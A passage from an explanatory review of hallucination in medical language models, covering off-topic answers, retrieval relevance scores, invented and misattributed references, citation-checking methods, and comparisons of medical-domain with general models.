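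The higher overlap suggests that fine-tuning made irrelevant text less common, but the supplement includes no answers from these versions. Some of the gain may also come from memorized training data. Kim, Ai and colleagues later excluded EYE-Llama from their tests on patient questions because its training data might have included those questions. The 76 forum questions may also have been in its training data.

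### Why models answer a different question

Weak instruction tuning probably explains many of these failures. Meditron's developers had released only a pretrained version, and Kim, Ai and colleagues found that it did not follow instructions on its own. In the follow-up study, they put a few worked examples in its prompt so that continuing the pattern would produce an answer. PMC-LLaMA had been instruction-tuned, but on conversations, examination questions and medical terms, none of which resembled filling in blanks or finishing abstracts.

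Training text can also appear in answers. Meditron was trained on many medical papers, so after a short, complete answer the most probable continuation may have been the start of a paper rather than the token that marks the end. A description of the same twin-pregnancy trial followed its answers to two unrelated questions, which suggests that the description came from the training text.

The dataset that EYE-Llama described in its answer seems to have come from the prompt. The instruction described an online forum where patients can ask ophthalmologists questions, and the answer described the dataset's source in almost the same words. The model probably continued the instruction as if it were part of a machine learning paper. Cutting each answer after its first sentence would have removed the irrelevant text from both models' answers but left EYE-Llama's false "Yes".

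In systems that use retrieval, the search can return passages that don't address the question. Suppose a pregnant woman asks whether she can keep using her glaucoma drops, and the search returns passages about using the same drops in old age. A model that summarises those passages faithfully gives a true answer to a different question. Retrieval can also attach irrelevant citations to a relevant answer.

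Es, James and colleagues (2023), in *Ragas*, a set of automatic tests for retrieval systems, measure this with a score for the retrieved text:

context relevance = sentences needed to answer the question / all retrieved sentences

A language model picks out the retrieved sentences needed to answer the question, and the score is the fraction it picks. If the question is about pregnancy and only 2 of 10 retrieved sentences concern it, the score is 0.2. In a test on Wikipedia passages, the higher-scoring passage was the one human annotators preferred in 70% of pairs, and the model had particular trouble picking sentences from long passages. Scoring the retrieved text and the answer separately still helps to distinguish a failed search from an unresponsive answer, according to *ragR* (2026), which describes a similar software package.

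### Medical chatbots on the web in 2026

OpenAI's store offers custom versions of ChatGPT, which anyone can set up with their own instructions and publish. In January 2026, Ogundoyin and colleagues found 6,233 medical ones. They tested 1,500: the 1,000 with the most conversations, 250 from the middle of the ranking and 250 from the bottom. They asked each chatbot a diagnostic question from MedQA five times.

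Another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, graded the answers from 0 to 1. The chatbots averaged 0.92, but about 25% of them scored 0.8 or lower. That share was 25% among the most used chatbots, 22% in the middle group and 30% among the least used. Ten open medical models, released between 2022 and 2024, averaged 0.46.

Ogundoyin and colleagues describe the low scores as low factual accuracy, but the grades don't measure accuracy alone. Each grade is the average of five parts: consistency with the prompt, factual accuracy, completeness, reliable citations and justified reasoning. An answer with full marks on four parts and zero for citations would score 0.8. Five chatbots scored zero because they declined to give medical advice. Their refusals left the question unanswered but contained no false medical claims.

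Ogundoyin and colleagues measured relevance with cosine similarity, which compares the embeddings of two texts (lists of numbers that represent their meaning) to see how close the texts are in meaning. For 41% of chatbots, the similarity between the answers and the case with its question was below 0.4. The paper's introduction and conclusion give 41% as the share that reached 0.4, but the figures for the three groups (37%, 54% and 44% below 0.4) show that it is the share below 0.4.

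A relevant answer can have low similarity to the case description, so the 41% figure is not the share of chatbots that gave irrelevant answers. A correct one-sentence diagnosis may have little in common with a long case description, while an answer that retells the case will resemble it closely whatever diagnosis it gives. The highest similarity for any chatbot was only 0.54, so 0.4 is not low for this test. Among the open models, Aloe-Alpha had the second-highest grade from Gemini (0.59) but the lowest similarity (0.23), and ChatDoctor had the lowest grade (0.20) but a similarity of 0.36.

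The researchers also reviewed answers from 300 of the chatbots by hand and agreed with the automatic scoring in 90.5% to 94% of cases. They did not report how many answers were off the subject, so the study does not show how often current chatbots give irrelevant answers. Entirely irrelevant answers may have become rare, because a chatbot that wrote only about unrelated trials should have scored close to zero, and the only five that scored zero had refused to answer. Subtler failures, such as an answer that ignores a patient's allergy, could still be common.

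Among the 1,000 most used of these chatbots, the number of conversations had almost no correlation with either Gemini's grades (−0.03) or similarity (−0.03), so popularity doesn't help in choosing one.

### Expert ratings

Experts can judge relevance directly. In *Large language models approach expert-level clinical knowledge and reasoning in ophthalmology* (2024), Thirunavukarasu, Mahmood and colleagues asked five ophthalmologists to rate answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to 87 questions from a mock specialist examination. The doctors scored each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy and, separately, for relevance to the question. They saw the answers in random order without knowing which model had produced them, and could consult the textbook's answer and explanation.

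All five rated GPT-4 higher on both scales. The table shows how far its average score exceeded GPT-3.5's.

| Ophthalmologist | Lead in accuracy | Lead in relevance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.54 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.74 | 1.27 |
| 4 | 0.84 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 0.51 |

The doctors rated the same answers, yet the third saw a gap in relevance almost three times as large as the fourth did. They evidently had different ideas of what makes an answer relevant. One may mark down an answer only if it goes off topic, while another may also penalise padding.

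The accuracy and relevance ratings may also have influenced each other. A doctor who has just read the right answer may rate a wrong one lower for relevance too, which would favour GPT-4, because it answered 69% of the questions correctly and GPT-3.5 answered 48%. Averaged over the five doctors, GPT-4 scored 0.74 higher than GPT-3.5 for accuracy and 0.72 higher for relevance. Comparing the relevance scores of only the wrong answers, or having different people rate accuracy and relevance, would help to separate the two effects.

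Some studies rate related qualities instead of relevance. Kim, Ai and colleagues had two ophthalmologists rate answers to 39 patient questions for factuality, specificity, completeness and safety. Llama 3 averaged 4.01 out of 5 for specificity, and the best version of LEME, now built on Llama 3, averaged 4.77. Scores this high leave little room for irrelevant answers, but specificity is not a substitute for relevance, because a vague answer can be entirely on topic.

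### The automatic answer-relevance score

Expert ratings are slow and expensive, so developers often use an automatic score that Es and colleagues introduced. It works backwards from the answer. A language model receives the answer without the original question and generates several questions that the answer might be responding to. Software converts these questions and the real one into embeddings, then averages their similarity:

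answer relevance = (1/n) × Σ sim(q, qᵢ)

Here q is the real question, qᵢ is the i-th generated question and n is the number of generated questions. The similarity is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings a and b:

sim(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

To calculate the cosine similarity of two embeddings, the software multiplies the two lists number by number, adds up the products and divides the total by the lengths of both lists, treated as arrows in space. For the short lists (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each length is 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers.

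Take the question about cataract surgery and LASIK again. The similarities below are invented to show the calculation.

| Answer | Questions a model might generate | Similarities | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| False, relevant: "Yes, a surgeon can do both at the same time." | Three rewordings of the real question | 0.98, 0.96, 0.94 | 0.96 |
| True, relevant: "No. Any LASIK should wait at least a month." | Two rewordings, and "How long after cataract surgery can I have LASIK?" | 0.97, 0.94, 0.79 | 0.90 |
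| True, irrelevant: "Cataract surgery replaces the cloudy lens." | Three questions about what cataract surgery does | 0.72, 0.68, 0.64 | 0.68 |

The score correctly ranks the irrelevant answer last, but it ranks the false answer first. "Yes" and "no" answer the same question, so the generated questions don't show which one the model chose. The true answer scores slightly lower because its useful advice about waiting leads to a slightly different question. Es and colleagues state that the score ignores factuality, so a high score should never count as evidence that an answer is correct.

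The score might also miss text that drifts off the subject. Part of EYE-Llama's answer about LASIK concerns datasets, and questions generated from that part would lower the average. But if all the questions were based on its opening sentence, the answer would score almost perfectly.

In the original test of the relevance score, Es and colleagues had ChatGPT write a question and an answer for each of 50 Wikipedia pages, then answer the same question incompletely. Human annotators chose the more relevant answer in each pair, and the score matched their choice 78% of the time. Asking ChatGPT to rate each answer from 0 to 10 matched their choice 52% of the time, and asking it to pick the better answer matched 40% of the time, when guessing would match 50%. Because the test compared complete answers with incomplete ones, it is only weak evidence that the score can detect answers on the wrong subject,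 and it is no evidence about medical answers.

*Evaluation of RAG Metrics for Question Answering in the Telecom Domain* (2024) reports that some generated questions were incorrect or trivial rewordings, and argues that a cosine value is hard to interpret on its own. The cosine score can in principle run from −1 to 1, as *ragR* notes, and no fixed value separates relevant from irrelevant answers. Before using it on medical questions, developers would need to compare it with expert ratings of the same answers.

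One way to catch false answers that score high on relevance is to also measure faithfulness, the share of an answer's claims that the retrieved text supports. *Evaluating Chunking Strategies for Retrieval-Augmented Generation on Academic Texts* (2026) combines the two measures to penalise answers that are confident and relevant but unsupported. If the retrieved text advises against combining cataract surgery with LASIK, the false "Yes" loses points for faithfulness. This method fails when the source is wrong, as with the planted preprints about bixonimania.

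## Invented and misused references

References let readers check an answer against its sources, but a language model generates them like any other text. It can therefore combine real surnames, a real journal and a plausible title into a reference to a paper that doesn't exist. It can also cite a real paper that doesn't support the statement it is cited for. A database search will reveal only the first kind of error.

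### Four questions about a citation

Checking a citation means asking whether the cited work exists, whether its details are right, whether it is about the topic, and whether it supports the claim. A citation can pass some of these checks and fail others.

*Retrieval Augmented Therapy Suggestion for Molecular Tumor Boards* gives an example. Researchers asked a language model to recommend treatments for combinations of a cancer type and a genetic mutation. One answer cited a 2021 melanoma paper by Mauduit and others in the journal eLife.

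The paper exists, and the first author and journal are right, but the title is wrong. The model dropped the first two words of the real title, "Analysis of long and short enhancers in melanoma cell states", and added a finding at the end. Enhancers are stretches of DNA that increase gene activity, so judging by its title, the paper is about melanoma but not its treatment. It could support a statement about how melanoma cells work, but it is unlikely to support one that a drug helps patients. The last check therefore depends on the sentence that cites the paper.

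| Check | How to do it | Can software do it? |
|---|---|---|
| Existence | Search databases such as PubMed | Yes, with some errors |
| Details | Compare the title, authors, journal, year and identifiers with the database record | Yes |
| Topic | Compare the paper's subject with the question | Roughly, by matching keywords or embeddings |
| Support | Compare the claim with what the paper reports | Partly, if a language model can access the text |

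Even a citation that passes all four checks can mislead. The planted preprints about bixonimania existed and supported the false claims chatbots made. *When fluency outpaces provenance* adds the question of whether a source is adequate for the reader's situation. For instance, a trial in adults may support a sentence about a drug but be a poor basis for treating a child.

Checking that a paper exists is harder to automate than it sounds, because software has to decide how close a match must be. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, searched three databases and scored each possible match from 0 to 100:

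score = 60 × title similarity + 20 × author overlap + 20 × year agreement

Each of the three measures runs from 0 to 1. Title similarity is the number of words the two titles share, divided by the number of distinct words across both. For the melanoma paper that is 8/15, which gives 32 points. The matching author and year add 40, for a total of 72. In the main results, Naser counts anything below 80 as hallucinated, so this real paper would count as invented. A citation with the right title and year but entirely wrong authors would score 80 and pass.

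Naser used a model with web search to check samples of the results. By this check, 71 of 75 references that scored between 65 and 79 were real, as were 8 of 75 that scored lower. The published hallucination rates range from 11.4% to 56.8% for ten mostly small models without retrieval, and they therefore overstate how often the models invented references.

Errors in checking references can distort the measured rate of invented ones far more than this. The first version of *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers about AI were phantoms. A second audit, using the reference lists in the papers' source files, found about 0.14%. At that rate, a checker that wrongly flags 1% of real references would raise about seven false alarms for every invented reference. According to *HALLMARK* (2026), an AI conference that automatically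 screened its 2026 submissions also reported a significant false-positive rate.

### The Reference Hallucination Score

Aljamaan, Temsah and colleagues (2024), in *Reference Hallucination Score for Medical Artificial Intelligence Chatbots*, proposed a standard way to grade references. A grader looks up each one in PubMed and, if necessary, Google Scholar, then adds points for errors:

| Item | Points if wrong or missing |
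|---|---|
| Title | 2 |
| Journal | 2 |
| Authors | 2 |
| DOI (a permanent identifier for a publication) | 2 |
| Publication date | 1 |
| Web link | 1 |
| Relevance to the prompt's keywords | 1 |

Aljamaan and colleagues gave six chatbots ten prompts on topics such as asthma in older adults and septic shock in infants, and asked for ten references each time. They scored the references from 0 (best) to 11 (worst). Google's Bard produced no references, and the other five chatbots' scores varied widely.

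| Chatbot | References produced | Median score | Wrong titles | Failed the keyword test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT 3.5 | 100 | 11 | 82 | 77 |
| Bing | 70 | 11 | 46 | 50 |
| Perplexity | 95 | 7 | 41 | 63 |
| Elicit | 100 | 1 | 0 | 58 |
| SciSpace | 100 | 1 | 0 | 60 |

Elicit and SciSpace are tools for searching research papers, which probably explains why they made no errors in titles.

The score combines whether a reference exists with whether its details are correct. A real paper with a misspelled author, no DOI and no link scores 5, and an invented paper with the right keywords in its title can score 10, but the scale has no cutoff for counting a reference as invented. The keyword test is also strict, since a relevant paper may fail it by using a synonym. No item measures whether the reference supports the answer, so a reference that contradicts the answer can still score 0.

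Later researchers have changed the scale. *Comparative Evaluation of AI Chatbots for Medical Research* uses five items worth one point each and drops the link and the keyword test. Seifi and Seyfi (2026), in *Hallucination Rate of Peer-Reviewed Citations Generated by Large Language Models*, use four levels: accurate, minor error, major error and completely fabricated. The four levels are an improvement because they separate invented references from those with errors.

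In March 2026, Seifi and Seyfi asked three models for ten recent references on each of ten topics in neurological intensive care. They switched off web search and told the models not to fabricate anything.

| Model | Fabricated | Any error, including fabrication |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 8% | 23% |
| GPT-5.3 | 27% | 69% |
| Grok-4 | 50% | 73% |

A missing identifier was a warning sign, since 54% of fabricated references had none, compared with 14% of accurate ones. But three of the 85 fabricated references had a working identifier, so a reader who only clicked the link would have been reassured. Models answering without web search evidently still invented references in 2026, although people who use a chatbot with web search should see fewer.

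### Retrieval and references in ophthalmology

*Enhancing Large Language Models with Domain-specific Retrieval Augment Generation* (Gilson, Ai and colleagues, 2024), from the group behind LEME, tested whether retrieval would give patients better references. GPT-3.5 answered 100 patient questions from the American Academy of Ophthalmology's forum, each with and without retrieval. The questions covered the retina, glaucoma, cataract, dry eye and uveitis (inflammation inside the eye), with 20 on each.

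The collection held about 70,000 documents, nearly all of them abstracts from ten ophthalmology journals. The rest were the Academy's practice guidelines and articles from EyeWiki, an encyclopaedia written by ophthalmologists. For each question, the software supplied the ten documents whose embeddings were closest to the question's. The researchers checked the first three references in each answer by hand.

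| | Without retrieval | With retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Real, with correct details | 52 (20.6%) | 151 (54.5%) |
| Real, with minor errors | 86 (34.1%) | 74 (26.7%) |
| Nonexistent | 114 (45.3%) | 52 (18.8%) |
| Total | 252 | 277 |

(The paper's abstract swaps the labels on the two error rates with retrieval.)

A model with ten real documents in its prompt still invented references, because it took only 173 of its 277 references (62.5%) from those documents and supplied the other 104 from memory. An invented paper can't be one of the retrieved documents, so all 52 invented references were among those 104. Half of the references from memory were invented, about the same share as without retrieval. Retrieval helped by replacing some references from memory with real ones, but it didn't make the rest more reliable.

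Deleting every reference that did not match a retrieved document would have removed all 52 invented references, but also 52 real ones. At least 22 of the references to retrieved documents contained minor errors, which this filter would not have fixed.

Ten raters (six medical students, three residents and one specialist) then scored the answers to 30 of the questions from 1 to 5, without knowing which answers had used retrieval. With retrieval, the score for evidence attribution (how well the references support the answer) rose from 1.85 to 2.49. Accuracy fell from 3.52 to 3.23 and completeness from 3.47 to 3.27, though the drop in completeness could easily be due to chance.

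| Topic | Accuracy, without → with retrieval | Evidence attribution, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Cataract | 3.91 → 3.41 | 1.94 → 2.71 |
| Glaucoma | 3.46 → 3.39 | 1.76 → 2.76 |
| Retina | 3.21 → 3.35 | 1.87 → 2.02 |

The accuracy figures are inconsistent. With retrieval, every topic scored at least 3.35, so the overall average cannot be 3.23. If the three topics count equally, the average is 3.38, and the drop in accuracy is about half as large as reported. The clear drop was on cataract questions, where the model had scored highest without retrieval.

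### Why better references can come with worse answers

A model can copy a correct reference from any real document in its prompt, but the document can improve the answer only if it contains the facts the patient needs. If it doesn't, the model may still base its answer on the document and leave out something it would have included without it.

Some of the same researchers later tested this explanation. In *Rethinking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine*, Kim, Sohn and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, a small open model, 100 patient questions and 100 examination-style cases, with and without retrieval. They listed the facts that a good answer to each question must contain. Eighteen medical experts then judged the retrieved passages, the citations and the answers.

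Only 21.8% of the 16 passages retrieved per question were relevant, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passages. Together, the passages contained 40.7% of the necessary facts. Fewer than half of the retrieved passages that the models cited were relevant. With retrieval, the share of GPT-4o's answers that the experts judged factual fell from 68% to 62%.

The effect on completeness depended on what happened to the evidence. The table gives the share of necessary facts that appeared in the answers.

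| Evidence for the fact | GPT-4o, without → with retrieval | Llama 3.1, without → with retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieved and cited | 63.7% → 66.8% | 51.9% → 57.1% |
| Retrieved but not cited | 63.2% → 58.8% | 52.0% → 50.7% |
| Not retrieved | 58.1% → 56.4% | 46.7% → 39.4% |

Retrieval helped when the search returned a relevant passage and the model used it. Otherwise, the models left out facts that they had given when answering without documents. Irrelevant passages were also associated with false statements, especially in the smaller model. When Llama cited a relevant passage, 94.0% of its statements were factual, compared with 85.3% when it cited an irrelevant one. These are associations, and questions with poor search results may also be harder. Difficulty is a less likely explanation for the omissions, however, because the same model had included those facts when it answered without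 documents.

Kim and colleagues then rewrote the search queries and trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages. On examination questions, this version beat ordinary retrieval on average for all nine models they tested, but the two strongest models did no better with it than with no retrieval. For such models, the main benefit of retrieval may be that readers can check the answer.

### Whether the source supports the claim

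SourceCheckup is an automated system for checking support. Its first version, described in *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2024), works in four steps:

1. GPT-4 writes a question based on a web page from the Mayo Clinic, the doctors' reference UpToDate or Reddit's forum AskDocs.
2. The model under test answers the question and lists web addresses as sources.
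3. GPT-4 splits the answer into separate statements, while other software downloads the sources.
4. GPT-4 compares every statement with every source. A statement counts as supported if at least one source backs it.

Three doctors checked 284 pairs of statements and sources. GPT-4 agreed with their majority view 88% of the time, while the doctors agreed with one another 85% of the time. The team then tested five models on 1,200 questions.

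| Model | Working links | Supported statements | Fully supported answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with web search | 99% | 69% | 54% |
| GPT-4 | 69% | 42% | 23% |
| Claude 2.1 | 62% | 25% | 14% |
| Mistral Medium | 54% | 22% | 12% |
| Gemini Pro | 41% | 14% | 8% |

Web search almost eliminated broken links, but 31% of the statements still had no support, partly because more than 20% of the answers from GPT-4 with web search listed no source. At least two-thirds of the answers that did list sources were fully supported. Close to 80% of answers were fully supported for questions based on Mayo Clinic pages, compared with around 30% for the more open-ended questions based on Reddit posts.

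SourceCheckup measures whether readers can verify an answer from its sources, not whether the answer is true, so a model could score perfectly by copying a web page.

The published version, *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025), covers seven models, 800 questions and 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50% to 90% of answers were not fully supported by their sources. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of statements lacked support and nearly half of the answers were not fully supported, similar to the results for GPT-4 with web search a year earlier.

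The format of a reference affects which check it fails. In *Med-V1*, Jin, Fang and colleagues (2026) asked GPT-4o and GPT-5 to answer 40 medical questions using seven citation formats. When the models gave only PubMed's identification numbers, every number led to a real article, but the cited articles did not support 96% of GPT-4o's claims and 86% of GPT-5's. PubMed numbers its articles in sequence, so a made-up number is likely to belong to a real article. For one claim about emollients (skin moisturisers), GPT-5 gave the number of an article on imaging in keyhole surgery.

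With ordinary written references, more citations failed the existence check, but those that passed more often supported the claim. In the three formats common in medicine, 61% to 83% of references matched a PubMed article. Across the five written formats, GPT-5's matched references failed to support the claim 45% to 53% of the time. These failure rates are approximate because a small language model judged support from titles and abstracts alone, and it was right about 75% of the time on a test set.

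People misuse references as well. Jin and colleagues ran the same model on 57,000 citations in clinical guidelines, and it flagged about 5% as contradicting their source. Reviewers examined 100 of these and confirmed 32, which suggests that roughly 1% to 2% of all the citations contradict their source, not counting any that the model missed.

*Large Language Models for Oncology Guideline Maintenance* reports that GPT invented 12 studies and took the wrong data from studies 15 times when drafting updates to a lymphoma guideline. Both GPT and Gemini also described modest treatment effects as "practice-changing". A checker that only tests whether a cited paper discusses the treatment would miss the wrong data and the exaggerated effects.

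### Models with web search in 2026

In recent measurements, models with web search invented a far smaller share of their references than the 45.3% measured for GPT-3.5. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested whether the links in models' answers work. They looked up each dead link in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, and classed it as stale if the archive had a copy and as hallucinated if it did not. The archive is incomplete, so some links classed as hallucinated may once have worked.

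Across ten systems answering general research questions, 3% to 13% of links were hallucinated according to this test. Google's deep research agent, which searches in many steps and writes long reports with over 100 links each, had the highest rate. OpenAI's equivalent had a rate of 3.5%, so a long report does not have to contain many invented links.

On a second set of questions written by experts in 32 fields, medicine had one of the higher rates of dead links. The rate was 17.4% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 7.1% for GPT-5.1 and 5.3% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These figures include links that once worked, so the rates of invented links are lower. Newer models have since replaced all three.

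Rao and colleagues also gave the models a tool that tests links, so they could replace bad ones before finishing an answer. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, used the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had flagged. The tool could not classify 10% to 20% of links, mostly because websites blocked it or required payment. It also tests only whether a page exists, so a working link to an irrelevant page passes.

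The length of the requested list also affects whether a model invents references. *Comparative evaluation of artificial intelligence–assisted literature search tools* reports no invented references from any tool when researchers asked for up to ten papers on a topic in cardiology. When they asked for longer lists of clinical studies, ChatGPT-5 invented ten references, or 17%. All ten came after the eleventh place in a list, and nine came from a request for 22 articles on a broad, emerging topic. A model that has run out of suitable papers may fill the remaining places with invented ones, so asking for a fixed number of references is riskier than asking for whatever the search finds.

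## Do medical-domain models hallucinate more than general ones?

In most direct comparisons so far, medical-domain models have hallucinated more than general-purpose ones. But the medical models were usually smaller or older, and some had little training in following instructions. These comparisons are therefore weak evidence that medical training itself causes hallucinations.

### The case for specialising

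The argument for training a model specially on medical text has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Models hallucinate because they lack medical knowledge.
2. Training on medical text supplies that knowledge.
3. Therefore, training on medical text reduces hallucination.

Early results made it plausible that specialised models perform better than general ones. OpenEvidence's *Do we still need clinical language models* summarises a study from early 2023, in which fairly small models specialised in patient notes and discharge summaries substantially outperformed larger models trained on general text. OpenEvidence makes a specialised product, so it has an interest in this conclusion.

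*EyeGPT for Patient Inquiries and Medical Education* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) presents EyeGPT, a version of Llama 2 for eye medicine. The model described morning glory syndrome, a rare malformation of the optic nerve, as "bilateral posterior superior temporal arcade spikes". A version that could search outside sources found relevant information about the condition. The version without search probably lacked the knowledge, and supplying it helped.

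Other hallucinations occur when the model already has the information. For the first version of their paper on medical hallucination, Kim, Jeong and colleagues had physicians review five general models' answers about 20 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. One task was to put the events of a case in order. This needed little medical knowledge because the prompt contained all the events, yet GPT-4o's hallucination rate was 24.6%, higher than when it suggested a diagnosis (22.0%). The rate for o1, an OpenAI model designed to reason at length before answering, was 0.25%.

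In the revised version, physicians attributed 64% to 72% of the remaining hallucinations to failures of causal or temporal reasoning rather than gaps in knowledge. One example of a causal error is identifying a drug as the cause of the symptom it was meant to treat. If the physicians are right, giving a model more medical facts would prevent at most about a third of these hallucinations.

That share is uncertain, because a test that asks for timelines will produce many timing errors. Physicians also often disagree about the type of error. In the first version, seven annotators' labels for the type of hallucination had an average overlap of only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. In one case, an annotator faulted GPT-4o for leaving out a gastric bypass from six years earlier, while two others faulted different parts of the timeline.

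Some medical models do better on medical tests than the general models they are built on, but others do not. Google's MedGemma 4B scores higher than its general base model, Gemma 3 4B, on several medical tests. The gain is large on MedQA (from 50.7% to 64.4%) and small on the medical questions in MMLU, a general test (from 67.2% to 70.0%). But OpenBioLLM-8B, a medical model built on Llama 3, scored 30% on case challenges from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, while the general Llama-3-8B-Instruct scored 64.3%. The 70-billion-parameter versions scored about the same on similar cases from the journal JAMA, with 66.4% for the medical model and 65% for the general one.

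Even if both premises were true, the conclusion would follow only if medical training did not make the model hallucinate for some other reason. Suppose a model answers 60 of 100 questions correctly, responds "I don't know" to 30 and hallucinates answers to 10. After medical training, it answers 70 correctly but never responds "I don't know", and it hallucinates answers to the other 30. It now hallucinates three times as often, even though its accuracy has risen by 10 percentage points.

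### Trap questions

An accuracy score can't show whether a model invented an answer or said it didn't know. In 2023, Pal and colleagues introduced Med-HALT, the Medical Domain Hallucination Test, which tests models with trick questions. The examples in this table are made up to illustrate the three kinds of trick question.

| Trap | Example | Good response |
|---|---|---|
| False confidence | A question about glaucoma drugs, with a note recommending a wrong option | The right option, despite the note |
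| None of the above | "Which of these drops lowers pressure inside the eye?" Atropine, chloramphenicol, fluorescein or none of the above | None of the above |
| Fake question | "Why does the left optic nerve digest sugar faster than the right?" | The question makes no sense |

Med-HALT also has four memory tests. In each, the model receives the abstract, title, link or ID number of a PubMed article and must produce the matching link or title. A model without access to a database must recall the answer or guess. These tests are more like requests for references than clinical questions.

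Trap questions test whether a model accepts a false suggestion or premise, not how often it makes things up when a patient asks an ordinary question. Scores also depend on instruction tuning, since a model that can't reliably choose an option will fail regardless of its medical knowledge.

*CLINIC* uses the same three traps in 15 languages. GPT-4o wrote the questions from MedlinePlus, the US government's health information site, and healthcare professionals reviewed them. In the false-confidence test, the added note might claim that many clinicians now prefer a certain drug because patients take it once a day. Three of the 13 models tested were medical (OpenBioLLM, UltraMedical and MMed-Llama).

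Averaged over the three traps, two of Google's Gemini models scored highest, and the medical models generally scored lower than the large general ones. Phi-4-mini, a small general model, scored lowest. On the English false-confidence questions, it scored 44.0%, compared with 68.2% for Llama 3.2, which is also small, and 75.9% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because small general models can differ by more than 20 points, it is risky to attribute a low score to medical training.

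For the fake questions and those with no right option, the model judge gave credit only if the answer was "none of the above" or pointed out that the question was wrong. An answer of "I don't know" scored zero, the same as an invented explanation. Two other tests in *CLINIC* measured whether models admit ignorance. One instructed the model not to answer if it was unsure. The other used questions about drugs approved in 2025, after the models' training data ended. The table shows the results in Russian, Vietnamese and Bengali, where the published figures are complete for all 13 models.

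| Models | Admitted being unsure | Declined to answer about an unknown drug |
|---|---|---|
| 3 medical | 40–42% | 51–57% |
| 3 small general | 71–91% | 38–63% |
| 4 large open general | 72–93% | 33–77% |
| 3 commercial general | 77–95% | 97–100% |

Small size doesn't explain the medical models' low scores in the first test. Llama 3.2, with 3 billion parameters, expressed uncertainty 74% of the time, while OpenBioLLM, with 8 billion, did so 41% of the time. This is the best evidence in *CLINIC* that medical training itself does harm. But the test counted every expression of uncertainty as honest, even when the model could have answered correctly, so a model could score 100% by never answering.

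On the unknown drugs, the medical models did about as well as the small general ones, and both groups did far worse than the commercial models. Differences in size or general training could explain that whole gap.

### Eleven models on seven tasks

The revised version of the most cited comparison, by Kim, Jeong and colleagues, tested seven general and four medical models on Med-HALT's seven tasks. The median share of responses without a hallucination was 76.6% for the general models and 51.3% for the medical ones. The best general model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 87.6%. The medical models, which included MedGemma, ranged from 28.6% to 61.9%.

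They then asked the models to reason step by step, which in the first version of the paper meant adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose above 97%, and across all the models and tasks, the instruction significantly reduced hallucinations in 86.4% of the comparisons. The instruction adds no medical facts, so the improvement is further evidence that many hallucinations do not come from missing knowledge.

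*Hallucination in Medical Imaging AI* (Alshahrani and Behzad, 2026) describes this result in its abstract as a reduction in hallucination of up to 86.4%, which is a different and much stronger claim. The review also repeats the two medians and presents them as a sign that narrow medical training makes models overfit, meaning they fit their training examples too closely and do worse on new ones. It adds no experiment to test this explanation, so it should not count as an independent finding.

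The effect size that Kim, Jeong and colleagues report does not match their test statistic. Seven general and four medical models make 28 pairs, and the reported statistic of U = 27 means that the general model scored higher in 27 of them. If the two groups did not really differ, a result at least this lopsided in either direction would occur in 4 of the 330 possible orderings, or 1.2%, which matches the reported p-value of 0.012. The reported effect size is −0.64, but 27 wins and one loss would give a size of 26/28, or 0.93.

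They also give a 95% confidence interval of 18.7 to 31.3 points for the difference between the groups. That seems too narrow, given that the four medical models differ from one another by more than 30 points. If the interval reflects only the variation between questions, it doesn't show how much the difference could change with four other medical models.

A low p-value shows that these four models probably did not rank near the bottom by chance, but it can't show why they ranked there. In the first version of the paper, the medical models were PMC-LLaMA, MedAlpaca and AlpaCare, all derived from Meta's early LLaMA models, and the general models included o1-preview, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0. The general models were newer and came from companies that spend heavily on instruction tuning. Any of these differences could produce the same ranking even if medical training had no effect.

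### Size, age and base model

Comparing models with about the same number of parameters is one way to remove the effect of size. *Readable but Not Controllable* (2026) gives hallucination rates for three medical models with 7 billion parameters and a general model with 8 billion, each tested on about 21,000 questions.

| Model | Base model and its release | All questions | MedQA |
|---|---|---|---|
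| PMC-LLaMA | LLaMA, February 2023 | 57.3% | 74.6% |
| Meditron | Llama 2, July 2023 | 55.7% | 74.2% |
| BioMistral | Mistral 7B, September 2023 | 44.6% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 Instruct (general) | Llama 3.1, July 2024 | 20.8% | 29.4% |

The general model hallucinated less than half as often as any of the medical ones. But the rates also fall steadily as the base models get newer, including among the three medical models, so the base model's age could account for much of the gap.

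MedQA questions are multiple choice, so a hallucination in that column probably means a wrong choice. PMC-LLaMA and Meditron were wrong almost exactly 75% of the time, the rate expected from random guessing among four options. They may have been unable to do the task at all, especially Meditron, which had no instruction tuning.

All four models did much better on questions about the findings of research papers, with hallucination rates of 1.8% to 7.2%. Llama 3.1 still did best, but the absolute gap was only a few percentage points. A model's overall rate therefore depends heavily on how many questions of each type the researchers include.

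A model's size and age still matter in 2026. Eric Oermann and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system, compared two specialised clinical products, OpenEvidence and UpToDate Expert AI, with the general models GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, according to TechTarget's *General-purpose AI beats out specialized clinical AI in some assessments*. The medical publisher JMIR reports that the general models did better on all three measures. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a researcher at MIT, told JMIR that general models often outperform smaller specialised ones once they are large enough to take in text, images or data from the specialty.

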